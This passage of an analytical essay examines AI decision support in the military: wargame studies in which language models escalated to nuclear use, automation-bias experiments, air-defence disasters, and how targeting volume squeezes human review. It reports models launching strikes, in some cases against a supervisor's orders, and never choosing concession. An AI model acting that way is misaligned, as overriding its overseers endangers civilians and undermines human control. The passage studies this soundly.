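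In Touchent's experiment, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every English run, even though Alpha was sure to win anyway. The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians, so the models met the goal as written. Real commanders leave many limits unstated because they expect a staff officer to know them.

People can also deliberately corrupt a model in ways that ordinary testing may miss.

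### Models in simulated crises

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list escalation as a risk, since a model may recommend tactically sound moves without accounting for their political consequences. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulated wargames. All five showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario.

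Those models are now several generations old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer ones. In that study, better reasoning did not remove the problem, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns across seven crisis scenarios. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other side's choice. The signal and the action could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

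At least one side made nuclear threats or sent similar signals in every game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single case.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full nuclear war |
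|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes accidental as well as deliberate escalation. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more escalatory one, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme moves into full nuclear war. Gemini was the only model that chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

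Deadlines seemed to increase escalation greatly. On a scale that reached 1,000 for full nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing badly. If a model advised a staff in the same way, the commander might never see a concession among the options.

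### What later tests suggest about the cause

Panda and Reddie think the models' training texts are a likely cause. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mainly with threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Much less has been written on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early.

League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggest that the rules of the game may be responsible instead. In their own wargame, two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute set their own aims and described their moves freely. The models avoided war, even after one side received tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do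 not claim to have settled the question.

NDM Bench provides some indirect evidence that including nuclear use in a fixed menu of options may not be enough to make models choose it often. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers about escalation, though nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%. These results come from single questions without an opponent who responds.

GPT-5.2 appeared in all three of the larger studies. It launched in 93% to 100% of runs in every version of Touchent's game and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's, but almost never recommended nuclear use in NDM Bench. The set-up evidently matters a lot, but the model matters too. In the scenario where GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 7% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

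### Whether games predict advice to a real staff

Panda and Reddie object that wargames exist to study human judgement, whereas games between models produce data on models. They are right that such games cannot forecast how human leaders would behave. But when a model advises those leaders, its tendencies become part of how they decide. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

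Games differ greatly from a real headquarters. Games push players to act, as League and Dawson note, while a real staff can wait, ask for more information or ignore the advice. A fielded system also has its own instructions, documents and tools, and may behave differently from the model alone. These differences could make its advice safer or worse. A staff might reject a reckless proposal, or it might keep rephrasing the question until the model recommends what the commander already prefers.

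A direct test would give many comparable staffs the same crisis and randomly assign some of them help from the actual system. Researchers could then compare how much force the plans used, whether the options included a concession and how often staff caught an error planted in the advice. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes a possible starting point: unclassified wargames in which intelligence officers work with AI assistants and report what helps. Jensen and colleagues also want experts to answer their scenarios, because without a human baseline nobody can tell whether 43% agreement is unusually low.

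League and Dawson propose a smaller experiment to test what causes escalation. It would keep the model version and scenario fixed, and vary only whether moves come from a menu and whether the game sets the goals. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. The result would help developers design prompts, but it would not show how officers respond to the model's advice.

### Remedies

*Restricting answers to a checked data set* should make a model less likely to fill gaps from memory. The mission-analysis tests suggest that this is not enough, since the models left things out and made mistakes even though they had been given the relevant documents. The data set can also become outdated.

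*Source links* let an officer open the document behind a claim. An officer who follows the link and checks whether the passage supports the claim should catch invented facts quickly. Links cannot show what a summary left out, and a link to an outdated entry would make the mistake look well supported.

The evidence for *narrow task limits* is better. Probasco and colleagues recommend confining language models to a defined set of tested tasks, and results from NDM Bench show why success at one task should not count as approval for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in crises, but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. However, limiting a model to fixed options can exclude answers it would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers on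 escalation and 39% of other answers. On arms control, every response that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options did not include.

*Repeated queries* reveal unstable answers, but when a question has two possible answers, a majority vote improves accuracy only if the model is right more than half the time. If the model is right 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority of five runs will be right about 94% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 32% of the time. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat many times on a scale that always reads too heavy.

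Asking different models can expose some of these biases, and the Pentagon's move to several suppliers makes that easier. But models trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes, as similar sensors do. Agreement also doesn't prove that the advice is safe. In NDM Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. Disagreement is easier to interpret. For 11% of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended no escalation in some runs and a nuclear option in others, so a staff that asked only once would have seen only one of those answers.

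## How people use the advice: over-reliance and under-reliance

An officer can reject a poor plan from a language model or a wrong symbol from an image recogniser, but can also ignore advice that would have saved lives. Whether a human decision-maker makes an AI-DSS safer therefore depends on how well that person can tell good advice from bad.

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In the case of the drone filming a vehicle beside a wood, an analyst makes an error of commission if the software labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher and the analyst passes the label on. It is an error of omission if the software draws no box around a real launcher and an analyst who would have spotted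 it unaided doesn't look. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting automated advice that should have been followed. An analyst who remembers the clouds that Maven labelled as school buses might dismiss a correct detection.

When the system does give advice, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
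| The advice is wrong | Automation bias (commission) | Correct rejection |

These labels are convenient for counting cases, but one bad outcome does not prove that someone was biased. A person who always follows a recogniser that is right 95% of the time will follow wrong advice in 5% of cases, and that may be the best anyone could do. Following wrong advice is over-reliance only if the person had some way of knowing it was wrong. A fair experiment therefore has to give people enough evidence to check the advice.

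### Why better software can hide its errors

A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but the operator is more likely to miss each one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

One likely reason is that checking finds fewer errors as the software becomes more accurate. If each check takes a minute, an analyst finds an error about every 10 minutes with software that is right 90% of the time, but only about every 100 minutes with software that is right 99% of the time. Few people stay alert for that long.

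Now suppose the analyst catches half of the first program's errors but only a fifth of the second's. Out of 1,000 detections, the first program makes 100 errors, of which 50 get through, and the second makes 10, of which 8 get through. The second program is still much safer, but a commander who assumed the analyst would still catch half of the errors would expect only 5 to get through.

Habitual reliance on a system's advice becomes dangerous when the system's accuracy drops without warning. The accuracy of the US Air Force's experimental target recogniser dropped this way when it received data from a new sensor.

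### An aircraft-identification task in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. This adviser was described as either having undergone extensive testing and training or still going through it. The person could then keep or change their first answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

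People with an intermediate AI background, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to change an answer on an algorithm's advice. Their predicted chance of switching peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

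The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it first appears, because its rates combine switches towards right and wrong answers. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86. AI background explained very little of the variation in who switched.

In a separate comparison, among people who had done badly during practice, the accuracy of their switches rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI can help people decide when to take its advice, at least if they are unsure of their own answers.

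Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong later changed their answer on an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a recommendation, so some of this switching was probably sensible.

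### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison included only the easier rounds in which the advice came from the algorithm. In these rounds, every identifying feature was at least partly visible, and people could check the advice against a guide.

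| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice, as the study counts it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed right advice or rejected wrong advice | 267 (51.7%) | 731 (45.9%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and the 8.3% describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 516 cadet trials behind the 3.9% appear to include every easy round with algorithmic advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Because the researchers randomised correctness, only about half of those trials, or 258, would have involved wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 trials, which is 7.8% of 258. This is close to the 8.3% from the regression, which used only wrong-advice trials and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust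 in AI. The same calculation gives 18.0% for the public, close to the regression's 18.2%. The regression figures are the relevant ones for a commander who wants to know how often people follow the software when it is wrong. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. If about 258 cadet trials had right advice, then 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected it almost 90% of the time. The study seems to count advice as followed only when the person switches answers, which would explain the high rate. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, and at that rate they would already have agreed with the algorithm in roughly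 200 of the 229 supposed rejections.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the advice from confidence in a first answer. They still conclude that aversion was significantly more common than bias in both groups, and that the cadets' training did not reduce it. The counts do not support either conclusion. Supporting them would require counting only the trials in which right advice contradicted a wrong first answer.

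The evidence is stronger that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but the study did not identify the cause. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets did have more AI background than the public, but AI background did not significantly predict errors in the regression, and the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for it. Practice scores did not significantly predict errors either, although the cadets scored 77% and the public 52%.

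One result does suggest good judgement by the cadets. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser had finished its testing as when it was still in training, and whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. Comparable members of the public hardly responded to the information about testing.

There are several reasons to be careful about applying these results to a headquarters:

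- Cadets are students. Serving operators have used real systems for months, which could make them either warier or more complacent.
- The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little for recognising aircraft, but it could still have changed how people regard advice from AI.
- The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because people had no chance to correct an answer unless the adviser had made a recommendation.
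- Nothing was at stake. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total for completing it.
- Only 45% of the cadets invited took part, and the public sample came from nine countries.

The algorithm was also right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two options. No armed force would knowingly field such a system. The experiment therefore shows how people treat advice from an unfamiliar source, but not how they treat it after months with software that is nearly always right. The research that Lyell and Coiera reviewed suggests that over-reliance is worse in that situation.

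### Experiments on life-and-death decisions

People deferred to bad advice much more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

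When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 participants, and in 67% in the second, with 423. The harm to accuracy was large:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy could fall below 50% because the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed with a person. If a person is right 65% of the time and the robot disagrees at random, the robot is right in only about 35% of the disagreements. The robot's agreement was also harmful, because it raised people's confidence by about 16 points without being evidence that they were right.

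The task explains much of the difference from the West Point results. Cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and the less confident they were, the more readily they reversed them. The participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military procedures. But an analyst in a real headquarters looking at a blurred shape may be just as unsure.

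The robot's appearance had little effect. People reversed their decisions in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65% with a machine that showed its answers in a text box, so plain software would probably not have prevented over-reliance.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a longer relationship, in which 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser in a simulated command centre for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers involved to sacrificing all the civilians.

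After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share was almost the same with a robot adviser (49%) as with a human one (48%). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

These shifts don't count as automation bias because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the second shift is hard to dismiss, and if the latest recommendation moved so many cadets, a staff's choice could depend on the order in which software presents its arguments.

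People can rely too much or too little on a machine's advice without being especially trusting or distrustful of machines. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* proposes that people average their own judgement with the machine's. Someone who gives the two equal weight will rely too much on a machine that gives bad advice and too little on one that gives very good advice.

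### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Two US air-defence disasters show what over-reliance and under-reliance can look like in combat, although neither fits its label perfectly.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis air-defence system combined radar tracking with missile control. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the system's recorded data were accurate and showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending only the type of identification signal that civilian aircraft use.

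The crew came to believe the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had selected it on his screen but left the equipment that reads identification signals pointed at the airfield, which military aircraft also used. He picked up a military signal, probably from a plane on the ground, and announced an F-14. Another crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed these reports on without looking at the console in front of him. The captain was fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats, and his large display could not show altitude.

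Navy medical experts suggested that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". One crew member later remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when it was six nautical miles away. The investigators concluded that this was its altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the water. They also thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

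The crew overrode a correct altitude reading, and some of them did so without looking at it. Accounts of the incident often say instead that the crew rejected a correct identification, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin do, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. That description goes too far, because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his 1988 review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft.

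*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, gives another explanation for the false report of a descent. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy jet that really was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer he got correctly described the jet, not the airliner. The 1988 investigation ruled out one form of track-number confusion and suggested that the crew member had misread his screen or mixed up range and altitude. If Cox is right, confusing design was more to blame than distrust of the system.

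Cox also describes an error of over-reliance from the same day. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the contact climbing and judged it to be an airliner. He said nothing because he assumed the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The system made the errors, and the crews did not catch them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace the failures partly to Army guidance, which made automatic engagement the default. Critics also said that training consisted of rote drills and did little to develop judgement. In some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track.

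Missile attacks were so rare compared with aircraft sorties that false alarms were likely. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official review that counted nine missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If every sortie passed a Patriot battery once, and the system mistook only one aircraft in 4,000 for a missile, there would still be about ten false alarms, more than the number of real attacks. An operator who had learned in drills to trust every missile label would have been badly prepared for this.

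John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Breaking Defense reports that the F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. These measures gave people formal authority but no better way to recognise a friendly aircraft.

Telling the Vincennes crew to trust their instruments more might have saved the airliner, but telling a Patriot crew the same thing would have made matters worse. Both crews needed to know which outputs were reliable. Aegis measured altitude well, while Patriot was much less reliable at distinguishing friendly aircraft from missiles.

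*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more of the blame for both disasters on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, long continuous operation made the system's tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Operators would not have corrected the fault by being more vigilant. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) likewise argues that the design of newer systems largely determines the conditions for oversight before anyone uses them.

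### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A popular proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Horowitz and Kahn, Kahn and colleagues, and Holbrook and colleagues all had participants do this, and Holbrook's participants still reversed themselves in most disagreements. Recording a first judgement is therefore not enough to stop people from deferring to the advice when they are unsure. It may still help, but these experiments could not test this because none included a group that saw the advice first. It also leaves a record of every disagreement, which an armed force could use to find out whether the person or the system is usually right.

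Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger versions, such as requiring a period of deliberation or showing advice only when someone asks for it. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but the task was planning healthy meals. Nobody has yet shown that they work for target identification, and both take time that an air-defence crew may not have.

The evidence for independent checks is stronger. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. People can only do this if they have other information to check the output against. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, the picture completely hid one of the three identifying features, so even a careful person could not be sure whether the advice was right.

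A second reviewer helps only if they also look at the evidence. If two people each accept 18% of wrong recommendations, and their errors are independent, both will accept only about 3%. On the Vincennes, the second check added almost nothing because the officer relied on colleagues he trusted instead of his own console. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved a target may also rely on that approval instead of the evidence. One way to prevent this is to hide the first decision until the second person has made theirs.

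Display design can make checking easier. After the shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended looking at ways to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Maven could show the date of the latest image beside each recommendation.

Explanations are a riskier remedy. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of Romeo and Conti's review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. In a medical experiment, clinicians' diagnoses were about nine percentage points less accurate with biased AI advice than without AI, even when the advice came with explanations. A language model can make this worse by giving a fluent reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Explanations are most useful when they point to evidence a person can check, such as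 the part of an image that led to a label.

Cadets also took into account what they were told about how thoroughly a system had been tested, but in Horowitz and Kahn's survey this information mattered less to people who distrusted AI in general. The information helps only if it holds for the conditions in which the system is being used. In both aircraft experiments, the "extensively tested" algorithm was wrong as often as the untested one, so people who trusted it more gained nothing.

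The evidence for training is promising but indirect. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users, which makes sense after the Patriot incidents. The West Point comparison is consistent with a benefit from military education, but the students chose their own schools, and those who choose a military academy differ from other students in many ways. Short courses are also a concern, because in the nine-country survey people with a little AI background switched more readily than people with almost none.

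The US Army could use its new eight-hour Maven course to measure the effect properly. Instructors could randomly choose which soldiers take it first, then give everyone the same exercise with errors planted in the software's output. Some of the errors should be targets that the software fails to mark, because neither aircraft experiment tested whether people notice those.

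## Speed, volume and the time left for human review

Even an operator who can tell good advice from bad needs time to examine it. The best-known performance claim about the Maven Smart System is that 20 people can now do targeting work that took about 2,000 in 2003. This claim is about labour and doesn't show whether each target now gets more or less human attention.

### Where the claim of 20 against 2,000 comes from

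In a 2024 study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, Probasco wrote that the corps could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

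Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. The study describes how the corps got the software built but omits details of its use because Maven was operational. It doesn't define "performance" or give either cell's number of targets, time per target or error rate. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by targeting efficiency.

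Later versions of the claim are stronger. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 did work that had required 2,000, and they mention an analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. CSIS dates the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. But matching a wartime cell's performance in an exercise doesn't show that a smaller team could do the same work in war. Scarlet Dragon ends with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell faced an enemy who could hide among civilians.

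The headcounts may not cover the same things either. The 2,000 could include people who supported the cell from elsewhere, while the 20 leave out the engineers at the 21 or more companies that helped develop Maven. Sensors and networks also improved between 2003 and 2022, so Maven doesn't account for the whole difference. A fairer test would have the same corps run the same exercise with and without the software. The saving in staff is probably still large, because these differences are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap, but the comparison doesn't measure accuracy.

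Army leaders hope to go much faster. Probasco describes a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. To meet that goal in a cell of 20 people, each working alone and doing nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### How many minutes each target gets

The time available depends on the number of nominations *N* that arrive in 24 hours and the number of reviewers *R* on duty at any moment:

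minutes per nomination = 1,440 × *R* / *N*

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers are always on duty. These figures are hypothetical.

| Nominations in 24 hours | Reviewers on duty | Minutes for each nomination |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 3.6 |

Keeping ten people on duty around the clock takes 30 people on eight-hour shifts, and they have 14.4 minutes per target only if nobody takes a break. If two people must examine each target separately, each has 7.2 minutes. Nominations also tend to come in bursts. If half of them arrive within four hours, even a single reviewer per target has only 4.8 minutes for each of those, unless a queue is allowed to build up.

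Whether 14.4 minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer has to establish without relying on the software's conclusion:

- Does the original image or intercept support the label?
- When did anyone last observe the target, and is it still there?
- Do the coordinates match the object in the image?
- Do the supporting reports come from separate sources, or do they repeat one another?
- Who uses the building or vehicle now?
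- How many civilians could the proposed weapon harm, and what is that estimate based on?
- Would a smaller weapon, a later strike or no strike serve the commander's purpose as well?

At two minutes each, the seven checks take 14 minutes and leave 24 seconds for the decision. If the volume doubles, the reviewer can finish only three checks. Two minutes is optimistic for some checks, since finding out who now uses a building may require new imagery or a call to another headquarters.

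More nominations bring more errors and leave reviewers less time to find them. Suppose 5% of nominations are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors when they have 14.4 minutes per nomination but only half when they have 7.2. Of 1,000 nominations, 50 are wrong and reviewers miss 5. If the volume doubles and the time for each review halves, 100 are wrong and reviewers miss 50, ten times as many. To get back to 5 missed errors at the higher volume, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5%. Nobody has published real catch rates for a targeting staff, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

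### Over-reliance without a biased operator

An organisation can rely too much on software even if none of its members has automation bias. Suppose that ten reviewers carefully spend 14.4 minutes on each nomination, and finish 1,000 of the 2,000 that arrive. If the staff's procedures require the rest to wait for review, some targets will escape. If the procedures let nominations go forward unless someone objects in time, half of them will go forward without review. The Army guidance that made automatic engagement the default for Patriot crews had a similar flaw.

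Other procedures also assume that the output is right, though less obviously. A form might require a written reason for rejecting a target but only a click to approve one, or staff might treat a database entry as verified because someone verified it years ago. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes much of the risk to workflows that depend on incomplete or outdated data, not only to the software's error rate.

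Staff cuts make this kind of reliance hard to reverse. A headquarters that has cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 has too few people to return to the old method when snow or a new enemy vehicle makes the image recogniser unreliable, even if the commander knows about the fault. It can either slow down or keep using output it has reason to doubt.

Pressure to report high numbers adds to the problem. If a staff reports how many targets it has processed, a reviewer who spends an hour on a doubtful target lowers the total, which doesn't include any strike that the review prevented. Kurilla's measure suited a development project because it let the engineers change direction freely, but in a war it would need to be reported alongside a count of errors.

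The software also narrows the options before anyone reviews them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems structure the decision before the human enters it. A reviewer who gets a target with three ranked ways to strike it will probably compare the three, and may not ask why this target came up or whether blocking a road would be enough. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that turning context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choice. Human staffs narrow options too, but a commander can ask a staff officer what they left out and why. A ranking program may have no record of options it never generated.

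A high volume of target nominations can have serious effects even when every nomination is correct. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back, sometimes because they could not strike everything. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. He and Yuval Shany argue that such a system removes a practical limit on destruction without any formal breach of the law. As one response, they discuss presuming a software-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that his argument is theoretical, and that armies fighting a bitter urban war might cause as much destruction without the software.

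### Whether human approval preserves judgement

Many officers think that keeping a person in the loop is enough to preserve human control. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes a process in which analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and the commander decides. US Army doctrine also reserves final approval for commanders. On this view, software that finds targets faster changes the information commanders receive but leaves the decision to them.

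Critics reply that approval can become a formality. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that people deliberate less when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them, or when a force comes to measure success by the speed and scale of its targeting. All the steps that Global Security Review lists would still take place, but people would give each one less thought.

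At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a software vendor, the two groups most likely to hold records of how long reviews take.

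One of the five organisations, Human Rights Watch, had already suggested a standard. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) sets conditions for lifting a proposed moratorium, including that speed and scale stay within "the cognitive capacities of users". It gives no figure, but one can be calculated from the formula for review time. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, ten reviewers on duty around the clock can handle 720 nominations a day, and a headquarters that wants more has to add people. A cap like this would at least make the trade-off between volume and review time visible, but it can't ensure that tired reviewers use the 20 minutes well.

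Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that people will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. In an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information eliminated this difference. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. The result weakens the idea that people habitually defer to machines, but workload remains a problem because even a sceptical reviewer with 2,000 nominations has only 7.2 minutes for each.

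Supporters' better answer to the workload problem is that reviewers can spend the saved time on hard cases. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 nominations are simple and take five minutes each. The ten reviewers then have 99 minutes for each of the other 100, far more than an even split would give. This advantage shrinks quickly as volume grows. With 2,000 nominations in the same proportions, each hard case gets 27 minutes.

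Sorting cases this way also requires someone to recognise the hard ones. An outdated entry for a former barracks may look easy because it has exact coordinates and several matching records.

Staff cuts can also use up the time saved. Drew Cukor estimated that analysis took only 3% of people's time before Maven. At that rate, 2,000 people would have done as much analysis as 60 people who do nothing else. Even if software did all the collecting, a cell of 20 would do far less analysis than that, whereas a cell of 60 could do the same amount with 97% fewer staff. This is only a rough illustration, because Cukor was not describing the 2003 cell and many of its 2,000 staff were probably not analysts. But it shows that a force could keep most of the labour saving without analysing each target any less.

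### The data that would decide it

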